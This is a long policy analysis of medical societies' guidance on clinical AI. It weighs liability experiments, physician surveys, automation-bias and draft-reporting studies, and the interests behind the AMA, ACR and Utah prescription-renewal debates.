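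Legal scholars had worried that malpractice law would discourage physicians from following AI when it recommends an unusual treatment. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this concern on 2,000 American adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment and added German participants, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American juries consist of laypeople.

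Participants read about a chemotherapy dose that had harmed a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and her physician had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful physicians could have made the same decision. The table lists the average ratings by the dose the woman received.

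| Dose given | Did the AI recommend it? | US adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | No | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Yes | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | No | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The journal prints one of the German physicians' averages as 60.07, which is evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

American adults rated a decision about 0.4 points higher when it agreed with the AI, whichever dose the physician gave. German physicians gave even more credit for AI support when the dose was nonstandard, about 0.8 points. For German adults, AI support made a clear difference only with the standard dose. All three groups gave their lowest ratings to a nonstandard dose that the AI had advised against.

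Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law does not necessarily discourage the use of AI. That is fair, but the differences are modest, and every average was above the middle of the scale, so participants mostly found the physician's decision reasonable. The researchers collected the answers in 2023 and 2024 and excluded nearly half of the original American sample for not finishing the survey or failing attention checks. Choosing a dose is also more a matter of judgment than identifying a nodule. A jury might forgive a physician for taking an AI's advice on a difficult treatment but still expect a radiologist to recognize that an apparent nodule is a blood vessel.

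Participants in these experiments read a short account online, which is not much like hearing opposing experts at a trial and then arguing with 11 other jurors. The results are therefore better evidence of which facts matter to jurors than of how often patients would win.

### Physicians' opinions on liability

Physicians don't agree on who should answer for AI errors. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* (Hwang, Hejazian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 surveys of physicians and trainees and found very little data on liability, with only three mentioning malpractice. German respondents generally expected AI to lower their risk, for example by improving documentation, while gastrointestinal physicians in the Netherlands saw legal uncertainty as a major disadvantage.

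Opinions differ on who should be responsible for an error. Respondents in Oman favored sharing liability between physicians and manufacturers, while respondents to an international survey placed the main responsibility on physicians. An Australian study of doctors who refer patients for scans suggested that hospitals should be liable for their staff's use of AI. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a bad outcome and another 41% favored sharing it with the manufacturer. Some radiologists could reasonably have agreed with both answers, because the first is partly a prediction and the second is a preference.

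Surveys about colonoscopy, where AI helps physicians find growths in the bowel, vary widely in how many respondents raise a lack of accountability for misdiagnosis. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* combined four surveys in which 132 of 275 respondents raised this concern. The weighted estimate was 38%, with a confidence interval from 9% to 73%, and the individual results ranged from 12% to 85%. Two of the surveys had respondents of similar seniority and national origin, yet 85% raised the concern in one and 19% in the other. Respondents in the second were much more familiar with AI, which may explain part of the gap.

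A society can't use these results to claim that its liability clause reflects what physicians generally want, because ACR's rule and the AMA's would each have support in some survey.

### Compensation funds

The man with the collapsed lung might wait years for compensation while the radiologist, the hospital and the vendor blame each other. Ueda and colleagues, a group that includes Japanese radiologists and lawyers, suggest a fund or compulsory insurance scheme, an idea they borrow from proposals for self-driving cars. It would pay patients quickly, at standard rates, without asking them to prove negligence, and then recover the money from those responsible.

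They also want specialist bodies to investigate AI accidents and near misses, and medical societies to keep updating their guidance on each party's duties. The investigations would aim to prevent further accidents, and penalties would be directed more at people who refuse to cooperate than at people who made a mistake. In the nodule case, investigators could ask the vendor whether other hospitals had seen the same error, which neither the man nor his radiologist is likely to know.

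Japanese law shows why the authors see a need for this. The health ministry has treated AI as a tool since 2018 and leaves the final diagnosis to the physician. Hospitals can be liable for their employees, but online software generally doesn't count as a "product" under Japan's product liability law, so a patient may find it harder to make the vendor pay. By contrast, the European Union's updated product liability directive extends strict liability to software, which means that a claim doesn't depend on proof of negligence.

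A fund could be inexpensive if serious injuries are rare. Suppose one AI-drafted report in 50,000 leads to an injury the fund must pay for, and the average payment is $100,000. A charge of $2 per report would cover the payments, though not the cost of running the fund. If injuries were ten times as common, the charge would be $20, and hospitals might question whether the software was worth the money.

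Deciding which injuries count is harder. The false nodule is an easy case as long as the hospital keeps the original draft. If the draft had instead left out a real nodule and the radiologist had also missed it, the fund would have to decide whether AI caused the mistake or the radiologist would have made it anyway. A fund limited to AI injuries would also treat two patients with the same needless biopsy differently. It would promptly pay the patient whose report was drafted by software, while the patient whose radiologist wrote the report alone would have to sue. Ueda and colleagues recognize that medicine is less predictable than driving, and want the scheme to define its coverage in advance.

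None of the American societies' documents in the table proposes such a fund. The AMA's demand that developers of autonomous systems carry insurance comes closest, but that insurance pays only after someone has established that the developer is liable.

Physicians may also come to face liability for not using AI. Both the AMA and Ueda and colleagues expect that AI could become part of the standard of care, so a physician who relied on personal judgment alone might have to explain why. The ACR requires a qualified end-user to be able to do the work without AI, but a physician who does so might one day have to justify that choice in court.

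## Checking the guidance against practice

Most of the societies rely on a physician to check what an AI system writes or recommends. This protects patients only if physicians catch most of the mistakes and have the time and training to look for them.

### How many errors get past a reviewer

Suppose a clinic produces N drafts, a share e of them contain an error, and physicians catch a share c of those errors. The number of errors that reach patients is then N × e × (1 − c). Developers can lower e, but the societies' guidance depends mostly on c.

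A 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues gives one estimate of c. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained errors. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 participants dealt with the errors inadequately. If those counts are out of all 20 physicians, the catch rate was between 25% and 35%. At 30%, the sum is:

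360 × 4/18 × (1 − 0.30) = 56

The physicians reviewed 360 drafts in total, 80 of them faulty, and would have sent about 56 of the faulty ones. Their catch rate of about 30% is more useful than these counts for estimating errors in a real clinic, because the researchers chose how many faulty drafts to include. The internist in the earlier note-taker example, who signed 100 notes a week and caught 90% of the faulty ones, let one through about every five weeks. With a 30% catch rate, the same internist would let through about seven in that time.

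Human review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that it cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, which implies a catch rate of about 88%. Speech recognition errors may be easier to notice than a language model's, since a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, while a language model's mistakes usually read well.

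The two rates in the formula probably affect each other. A physician who finds a mistake in every fifth draft has a reason to stay alert, but one who has just read 200 good drafts may not. Better models could therefore lower the catch rate, although patients would still be safer as long as the error rate fell faster.

### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

The most direct test of physicians' judgment is a randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

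Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The loss may have been larger for physicians who looked at the advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants did.

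All of the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. That is more training than most societies ask of their members, but it didn't fully protect the physicians from flawed advice. The course may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

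Experience seems to offer some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

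*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, tested the effect of false findings by having nine readers assess brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as unremarkable when working alone, but only 7 of 30 when the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both cases. Neither experiment used software that writes text, but both support radiology's rule that the person checking an AI tool should be able to do the work without it.

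Less experienced physicians may benefit most from generative AI and also be the easiest for it to mislead. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but didn't help specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit. A hospital that restricted such a tool to specialists would prevent some harm but lose most of the benefit.

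Warnings about unreliable AI may not help much. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. The paper also reports that an AI assistant in pathology improved performance overall but led readers to make mistakes on hard cases.

Results from ordinary clinical work can look more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial with real patients. The researchers checked whether physicians' notes differed when patients had used the chatbot, which would suggest that physicians were copying its assessments. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart. But the researchers didn't plant any errors, and this method could easily miss a few bad decisions among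 many good ones.

### When the physician is wrong and the AI is right

The formula counts only AI errors that physicians fail to catch. Physicians also reject correct advice, and in one recent study they did this more often than they missed AI errors. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, a program that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answers with their sources and could change their original answers. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

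In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in 31 of these and abandoned it in 17. In another 171 decisions, the physician was initially wrong and CORA was right, and physicians kept their wrong answer in 61. They therefore ended up wrong more than three times as often by trusting CORA too little as by trusting it too much.

By these counts, CORA alone was correct in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so a physician who accepted every CORA answer would have been right more often than the average physician who reviewed them.

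Other researchers have found similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. Physicians using AI still didn't clearly outperform the AI alone. In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed strongly by itself.

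This evidence is not a good reason to remove the physician, because a test question already contains the relevant facts, while a real patient may forget to mention a symptom such as nosebleeds. But it does mean that requiring review can lower accuracy as well as raise it. The societies wrote much more about accepting bad output than about rejecting good output.

The CORA study is also relevant to SGIM's request that developers provide obvious ways to verify what a model writes. Citations are a natural way to do this. Physicians adopted correct advice in 77% of cases when they judged that a source supported it, compared with 34% when they didn't. But when CORA was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases when a source seemed to support the mistake, compared with 23 of 25 when none did.

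Those last groups are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't randomly assign the citations. Some physicians may have rated a source as supportive because they already found the answer convincing. A second look at the questions might also have raised accuracy a little without any AI, and the study had no comparison group to test this. Because the physicians had to commit to an answer before seeing CORA's, they probably resisted bad advice better than they would when starting from a draft.

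### Radiologists correcting AI drafts

Studies of draft reports are more encouraging than the experiments with wrong advice. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), one radiologist and two residents wrote reports on 20 chest CT scans, starting from either a standard template or a simulated AI draft. The researchers had planted one to three errors in the drafts for half of the scans. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) studied live care at Northwestern Medicine, comparing 11,980 X-ray reports that began as AI drafts with the same number that the same radiologists had written earlier.

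Eun Kyoung Hong, the radiologist who criticized drafting models' measurements, led two further studies. Health Imaging covered the first in *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*, and Radiology Business covered the second in *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*.

| Study | Readers and images | Time per report | Quality with drafts |
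|---|---|---|---|
| Acosta and colleagues | 3 readers, 20 chest CT scans | Median fell from 573 to 435 seconds | 0.27 significant errors per report, against 0.38 without; difference could be chance |
| Huang and colleagues | 22 radiologists, 11,980 X-rays with drafts | Mean fell from 189 to 160 seconds | No difference found in blinded peer review |
| Hong's first study | 5 radiologists, 758 chest X-rays | Fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds | Agreement and quality scores rose |
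| Hong's second study | 5 radiologists, 756 chest X-rays | Fell by about 25% | Radiologists accepted more drafts as the study went on |

In the CT experiment, readers evidently removed many of the planted errors, because the 30 reports that began as drafts contained only about eight significant errors from any source. But the study had only three readers, so it could easily have missed a harmful effect. Four of its seven authors work part-time for a radiology AI company.

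The Northwestern study is the best evidence that review can work in a busy department. Reviewers who didn't know which reports had begun as AI drafts rated 800 reports and found no significant difference in accuracy. Radiologists later issued corrections to 17 of the AI-assisted reports and 16 of the earlier ones. They also edited the drafts heavily rather than simply signing them. For a typical chest X-ray, the words they changed, added or deleted amounted to 31% of the draft's length, and for other X-rays the figure was 63%.

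Huang and colleagues didn't randomly assign the drafts, and radiologists could choose when to use them. The researchers also didn't count how many draft errors the radiologists caught, and the study was too small to provide much evidence about rare, dangerous mistakes. In a separate test on 97,651 X-rays, the model's output failed to trigger an alert for 9 of 33 unexpected collapsed lungs that needed urgent attention. At that rate of one miss in about 10,850 X-rays, the 11,980 drafts in the main comparison would have contained roughly one. A department could have excellent review scores for months without learning whether its radiologists would catch such a miss.

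The growing acceptance in Hong's second study is hard to interpret. If the software stayed the same, the drafts didn't improve during the study, so the radiologists must have changed. They may have learned that the drafts were reliable or begun to check them less carefully. Hong and her colleagues called for research on how increasing confidence in AI affects radiologists' decisions.

Less experienced radiologists can benefit from AI drafts too. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who edited AI drafts averaged a quality score of 4.36, compared with 4.12 for those who wrote their own reports. A senior radiologist then revised every report before it went out. Having two people review each report is probably safer than having one, but many departments can't spare that much of a senior radiologist's time.

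A fair test of review must also compare reviewed drafts with reports written without AI, because those contain mistakes too. Radiologists who assessed a drafting model called MAIRA-X found sentence errors in 12.3% of its chest X-ray reports and 11.0% of the original reports, according to *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025). Among 1,000 reports of each kind, that would be 123 faulty drafts and 110 faulty originals. Correcting 11% of the faulty drafts would leave about as many as there were faulty originals, and correcting 30% would leave 86. These correction rates are illustrative, and the calculation ignores omissions and the severity of errors. Still, when drafts are nearly as good as ordinary reports, even mediocre review can improve on current practice.

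### Skill after regular AI use

Review also depends on physicians keeping the skills to do it. The best evidence on this comes from studies of colonoscopy software, which marks possible growths on the video and doesn't use generative AI.

In a Polish study led by Budzyn, physicians found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before their clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterward, as *Augmentation or erosion?* reports. The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have contributed to the fall.

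*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a study in Norway, found no such loss. The researchers followed 13 physicians through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often a physician found at least one growth of 5 millimeters or more. Among the seven less experienced physicians, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. The first and last rates were almost the same once the researchers adjusted for which physician had performed each colonoscopy. The rate for the six experienced physicians stayed between 27% and 28% throughout.

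Results varied among the 13 physicians, with six finding fewer growths at the end than at the start and five finding more. The study also doesn't rule out a meaningful loss, since the confidence interval for the experienced group is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. Some of the less experienced physicians performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because of when they measured skill. The Polish physicians were still using AI for other patients at the time, while the Norwegians had stopped. A loss of skill might therefore be temporary. If so, physicians could recover their skills after a hospital gave up a tool permanently, but they would have no time to readjust if the system failed suddenly. The WMA's advice to practice periodically without AI is meant to address that problem. Neither study shows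 what happens to a radiologist who edits AI drafts for years, or to a resident who learns diagnosis with a chatbot.

### Whether members can do what the guidance asks

Two surveys from early 2026 give some idea of how prepared physicians are. The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 physicians between 15 January and 2 February for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). It asked them which of 17 uses of AI, including visit notes, research summaries and help with diagnosis, were already part of their practice.

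The AMA announced in a press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices. According to the survey report, 72% of the 1,342 who answered the question chose at least one use. The 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The 2023 survey, which had no "unsure" option, found 38% using AI. Use therefore nearly doubled, whereas the press release says it more than doubled. Part of the rise may reflect changes to the list of uses.

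The 9% also matter because a physician who doesn't know which AI tools the practice has can't review their output or tell patients about them.

The American Psychiatric Association surveyed its practicing members in the United States and Canada between 10 January and 1 February, and more than 2,000 responded. In April it reported that 26% used AI for clinical notes and 16% for administrative tasks, but it corrected these figures in June. Its article *How AI is Being Used in Psychiatry* (2026) now gives 20% and 12%, and adds that 40% have not used AI in their practice. That is hard to reconcile with the article's statement that most psychiatrists don't use AI, unless many of the other respondents have tried it and stopped.

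Neither association reports a response rate or explains how it selected the physicians it invited. People interested in AI may have been more likely to answer. The AMA publishes the wording of its main questions, but the psychiatrists' summary gives only short labels, so readers can't tell whether "used" means once or every day.

Training is the weakest point in both surveys. Among the psychiatrists, 80% were very or moderately concerned that mental health professionals lack adequate training in AI, though 83% described themselves as at least somewhat informed. The American Medical Association asked physicians about their own training and found that 27% had received none from any source. Only 11% of those who had received some reported a lot, or about 8% of all respondents. The American College of Radiology's rule that an end-user must have trained on each tool is therefore demanding, at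 least outside radiology.

Physicians were already making this complaint in 2021 and early 2022, when Heinrichs, Kies and colleagues surveyed 498 German physicians, most of them radiologists, for *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2025). Of those surveyed, 58% thought medical education didn't cover AI enough.

About 70% of physicians in the AMA survey were very or somewhat concerned that medical students and residents would lose skills because of AI, but only 28% were as concerned about losing their own. Some of this gap is reasonable, because experienced physicians have already learned the work. But experienced readers in the mammography experiment also followed wrong suggestions, so some respondents are probably overconfident.

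Time is another obstacle. *For the record* describes a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that rate, a physician with 20 patients a day would spend 90 minutes editing, though writing the notes from scratch also takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians, which found that correcting an AI-drafted reply to a patient may take longer than writing one. If so, the physicians who follow the guidance most carefully gain the least from the software, which gives busy clinics a reason to skim the drafts.

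The psychologists' advice to ask patients about chatbots is much easier to follow, and the AMA's results suggest that it's needed. Thirty percent of physicians believed that most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% reported that most of their patients told them so, and 29% had never heard it from any patient.

### Whether guidance changes behavior

None of these trials or surveys measures whether a society's guidance has changed what physicians do. The AMA and the American Psychiatric Association don't report asking members whether they had read or followed the guidance. The growth in AI use since 2023 doesn't show that the guidance had an effect, because physicians would probably have adopted note-writing software without it.

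The AMA survey contains some indirect evidence about the societies' influence. Employers were the most common source of AI training, although the survey also listed professional societies as an answer. Physicians cared less about recommendations from leaders in their practice or specialty than about proof of safety and protection of patients' data. Asked what would most help them evaluate or adopt a tool, 33% chose clinical evidence and 25% chose a step-by-step guide. A document like the radiologists' practice parameter comes closer to meeting that demand than a statement of principles does.

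The survey also suggests that the AMA's long argument over disclosure may not have matched its members' priorities. Physicians ranked seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. Clear liability rules came first, and further requirements to tell patients about AI came last. Physicians may therefore follow a disclosure policy without much enthusiasm, but the ranking doesn't settle whether patients should be told, because the question was about physicians' trust.

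A society could test its influence fairly cheaply. The American Psychiatric Association, for example, could remind a random half of its members not to enter patient data into public chatbots, then survey both halves anonymously a few months later. Radiology departments keep records, so the College of Radiology could check how many had an AI inventory and local test results before its parameter took effect in October 2026, and how many have them a year later. Some departments would have made these changes anyway, so the College would learn more by first sending practical help to a random selection of departments and comparing their records with those of departments still waiting for it.

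## Judging whose interests the statements serve

The societies nearly always give patient safety as their reason for keeping physicians in charge of AI, but their statements have at least three possible explanations. Societies may be applying clinical knowledge to protect patients. They may be defending their members' control over work, since a rule that only a physician may use an AI tool also protects that work from nurses, software companies and other physicians. Or they may be extending their field's existing rules on regulation and liability, and such a rule may simply repeat what the law required before ChatGPT.

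### Two sociologists on professional control

The second explanation comes from the sociology of professions. Andrew Abbott argued in *The System of Professions* (1988) that we should understand a profession by looking at the work it controls. He called the link between a profession and its work "jurisdiction." Professions compete for jurisdiction before lawmakers, in public opinion and in the workplace. One may win full control, or they may agree that one will work under the other's direction or keep only the right to advise. New technology can reopen an old settlement by letting other people do the work.

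Eliot Freidson was more interested in self-regulation. In *Profession of Medicine* (1970), he described how physicians had won the right to control the content of their own work. They justified this control by claiming that outsiders lack the knowledge to judge the work, that physicians are conscientious enough to do it unsupervised, and that the profession will deal with those who aren't. Freidson doubted the third claim. But in *Professionalism: The Third Logic* (2001), he defended professional control as an alternative to leaving work to markets or managers.

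Neither author's theory requires physicians to be insincere. They may believe that patients are safest in their hands, and they may be right.

Appeals to safety don't show whose interests a statement serves, because everyone makes them. Ashley (2026), in *More Than a Role Dispute*, analyzed what three bodies told an official review of physician associates in England, who do some of doctors' work but don't have a medical degree. All three raised safety, standards and responsibility. The doctors' association used them mainly to defend the boundary around medical expertise, the regulator to argue for better regulation, and the associates' own body to stress what its members contribute.

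The explanations do make different predictions about what societies will ask for.

| Question | Protecting patients | Defending control | Extending existing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may check AI output? | Anyone who demonstrably does it well | Members of the profession | Whoever the law already licenses for the task |
| What would loosen a restriction? | Good evidence of safety | Very little | A change in the law |
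| Who answers for errors? | Whoever can best prevent them | Preferably someone else | Whoever answered before AI |
| Which duties will members accept? | Those that help patients | Those that keep others out | Familiar ones |

### The radiologists' model law

The American College of Radiology's *Model Legislative Language* (2024) is a working draft of a law for legislators to adopt. It would allow only physicians who can read the images unaided to use an imaging AI device, and would require them to check all relevant output before anyone made a decision about the patient's care. Hospitals and practices would have to monitor each device continuously and record how often physicians overruled it, and regulators could penalize those that didn't comply.

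The American College of Radiology (2023) had already given a safety reason for such checks in comments from September 2023. It wrote that a fully autonomous system would probably need the strictest review before sale and continuous monitoring afterward, because no qualified person would be there to notice unexpected problems. This argument is sensible, and it would allow autonomous AI that passes the review. The draft law would prohibit even those systems, and it includes no evidence for the stricter rule.

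The draft would let some physicians other than radiologists use AI, such as a cardiologist who can read heart scans. But it excludes physicians who could read a scan only with the AI's help, and everyone who isn't a physician, however skilled, even though specially trained radiographers in Britain already report on X-rays. *Studying the Potential Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Physician Autonomy* cites earlier research by Lombi and Rossero that found a perceived risk that radiologists would lose authority to other clinical professionals because of AI. The draft would reduce that risk.

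The right comparison for patients depends on whether a radiologist is available. An emergency physician with an AI tool may read a head scan worse than a radiologist would, but at three in the morning in a small hospital, the alternative may be a long wait. A law written only to protect patients would probably make an exception for such cases or at least require evidence about them, but the draft includes no such provision.

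ACR also offers alternative wording that covers any AI device supporting diagnosis, prognosis or treatment. Read literally, it would stop a nurse from using a sepsis alert and a patient from using an AI-controlled insulin pump at home. ACR can hardly have intended this, and seems to have replaced "imaging" with broader terms without working through the consequences.

The draft would benefit ACR as an organization too. It would require hospitals and practices to take part, where feasible, in AI registries run by national specialty societies. ACR runs one, described as the world's first in an announcement reprinted by the ICE Community (2026). A registry may well improve care, but the draft doesn't explain why a university or a government agency couldn't run it.

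### The AMA's rule for autonomous tools

On 9 June 2026 the AMA's delegates voted to seek laws on autonomous and semiautonomous AI, including tools that diagnose or prescribe. Henry reports that such tools would have to fit into a physician-led team, work at the direction of the treating physician, and have transparent, auditable data on safety and efficacy. Because all of these requirements would apply, even a tool with excellent safety data would need a physician to direct it. This fits the control explanation better than the patient-safety one, under which good enough evidence should loosen the rule.

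The delegates' arguments were mixed, according to a MedPage Today report that Awesome Capital reposted as *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026). Avani Patel, a Mississippi physician, passed on a colleague's story about a program that diagnosed diabetes from a result of 11.2. The program had mistaken the patient's hemoglobin for HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. The story is a good argument for having somebody check the program's work, but a nurse or a pharmacist could have caught the mistake as easily as a physician.

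Leanna Knight, a delegate for residents and fellows, warned that companies might deploy AI mostly in poor communities, whose patients would get "algorithmic care" while others saw a physician. She also told the meeting that physicians had "all made huge sacrifices" to enter the profession. She may have seen no conflict between her point about patients and her point about physicians.

The American Academy of Family Physicians wanted the AMA to study the subject instead of passing a resolution. Its speaker, LaTasha Seliby Perkins, still thought AI was unsuitable for clinical decisions unless a physician verified its output. The AMA's delegates both set conditions for autonomous tools and ordered a study of how states might license them.

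They could have gone further. In *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, Tyroch (2026) had asked the AMA's section for private practice physicians to support a model law against using AI as a substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care, and another prohibiting the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licenses for AI. The preamble lists AI's benefits, pending bills and the Utah pilot, but gives no evidence that AI prescribing harms patients.

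Long before AI, the AMA fought what it considers inappropriate expansions of other professions' work, which it calls "scope creep." Its *8 ways the AMA is fighting for physicians across the nation* reports that scope of practice is a top-five legislative priority for 2026 for 89% of survey respondents. Fierce Healthcare reported that delegates at the June meeting also opposed calling physicians "providers." The AMA says that all this protects patients. But it took the phrase "physician-led team" from a campaign about nurses and other clinicians and applied it to AI, which suggests that it did not derive the rule from studying AI.

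### Utah's automatic prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah began a 12-month pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes, hypertension and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), and physicians were to review the system's output for the first 250 patients. A human must write the original prescription, and News From The States adds that the system can't renew controlled or addictive drugs. Seliby Perkins nevertheless included controlled substances when she criticized AI refills at the AMA meeting.

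State officials told Fortune (2026) that the program would cut costs, prevent gaps in medication and relieve rural clinicians. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, replied that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight always put patients at risk. He was stating a general principle and offered no evidence about this system.

The American College of Physicians (2026) gave a fuller answer in a letter to Utah's Medical Licensing Board on 25 June. It said that deciding on a renewal may involve considering new symptoms, laboratory results, side effects and interactions with other drugs, and that a refill request can be the first sign that a patient is getting worse. The college also pointed out that physicians had rejected some of the renewals the AI approved, or had asked for more information.

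ACP was right to question Doctronic's main figure. *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (Axios, 2026) reports a state spokesperson's statement that the company's data showed its system agreed with physicians in more than 99% of cases. But if physicians would approve 99 of every 100 requests, a program that approved everything would agree with them 99% of the time and miss every patient whose drug should be stopped. The review of 250 patients can't rule out rare harm either. Even if none of them had suffered a serious error, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%, or 12 in every 1,000 renewals.

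Supporters of the pilot reply that real-world evidence can only come from trying the system. Allen (2026), a medical student who has published on AI in health care, called the pilot "sorely needed" because such data are scarce. The first phase could provide some data, because a physician must approve each renewal. The physicians should decide before they see the AI's decision, since otherwise automation bias will inflate how often they agree with it. Someone independent should also analyze the results. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor who thinks the pilot should be analyzed, not dismissed, found no plans for an independent evaluation, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. She also noted that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for harm.

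ACP opposes autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe, effective and fair. That seems to fit the patient-safety explanation, but ACP also requires "appropriate physician oversight." If this means periodic audits, a good system could meet the standard. If it means that a physician must approve every renewal, no autonomous system could meet it, whatever the evidence. The letter's objection to renewals without "contemporaneous physician review" suggests the stricter meaning.

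Some of the opposition came from people with no medical jobs to protect. On 20 April, the licensing board called for the state to suspend the pilot, and Public Citizen, a consumer group, supported the call. This shows that one can reach the societies' conclusion without sharing their interests, but it doesn't prove that the societies had the same motive as these other opponents.

The AMA's rule is hardest to defend for a patient with no regular physician. Suppose a woman's doctor retires and her blood pressure pills run out before she can find a new one. An autonomous renewal might prevent a dangerous gap in treatment, but the AMA would want a treating physician to direct the tool, and she doesn't have one. ACP acknowledges that interrupting treatment can cause serious harm, but its letter gives no estimate of how often this happens now. Utah would need that estimate to compare the risk of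 interrupted treatment with the risk of autonomous renewal.

### Bills to license AI

The societies' most direct critics want states to license AI. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is a model bill that would create a new kind of health care provider, a company licensed to offer clinical services through AI. These companies could start with a two-year provisional license under state supervision, and they would carry malpractice insurance and tell patients when AI was treating them. A form of the bill has reached Iowa legislators as *House Study Bill 766*, and ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act* would create the same kind of license.

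Cicero accuses physicians' groups of self-interest fairly openly. Its bill states that oversight should protect public health rather than "the economic interests of traditional healthcare professions." It also argues that shortages and long waits are harming patients now, and that people will use AI outside the health system if they can't use it within the system.

The second argument is strong, as psychiatry's experience with chatbots shows. But Cicero's bill has beneficiaries too. It would limit some damages against companies with provisional licenses and require private insurers to recognize the new providers, and Cicero promises investors "the certainty they need to deploy capital." If physicians' interests are a reason to discount the AMA's safety arguments, these interests are a reason to discount Cicero's arguments as well. The same reasoning applies to AFT's *Healthcare workers warn*,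 in which the union opposes the bill partly because AI could replace licensed clinicians.

The study the AMA's delegates ordered covers the licensing of autonomous AI, though the June policy doesn't name Cicero's bill. The AMA has since taken a position in Washington state, where the medical commission proposed to declare that AI cannot hold a medical license. According to the American Medical Association (2026), Whyte supported the proposal as a natural reading of existing law. He also welcomed language that leaves physicians with final authority over care and over whether to use AI.

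He objected strongly to another part of the proposal, which would have made physicians fully responsible for any harm from an AI tool, even one their employer required them to use. Final authority without full responsibility is roughly what the control explanation predicts. In Freidson's account, physicians asked for autonomy on the understanding that they would answer for the results.

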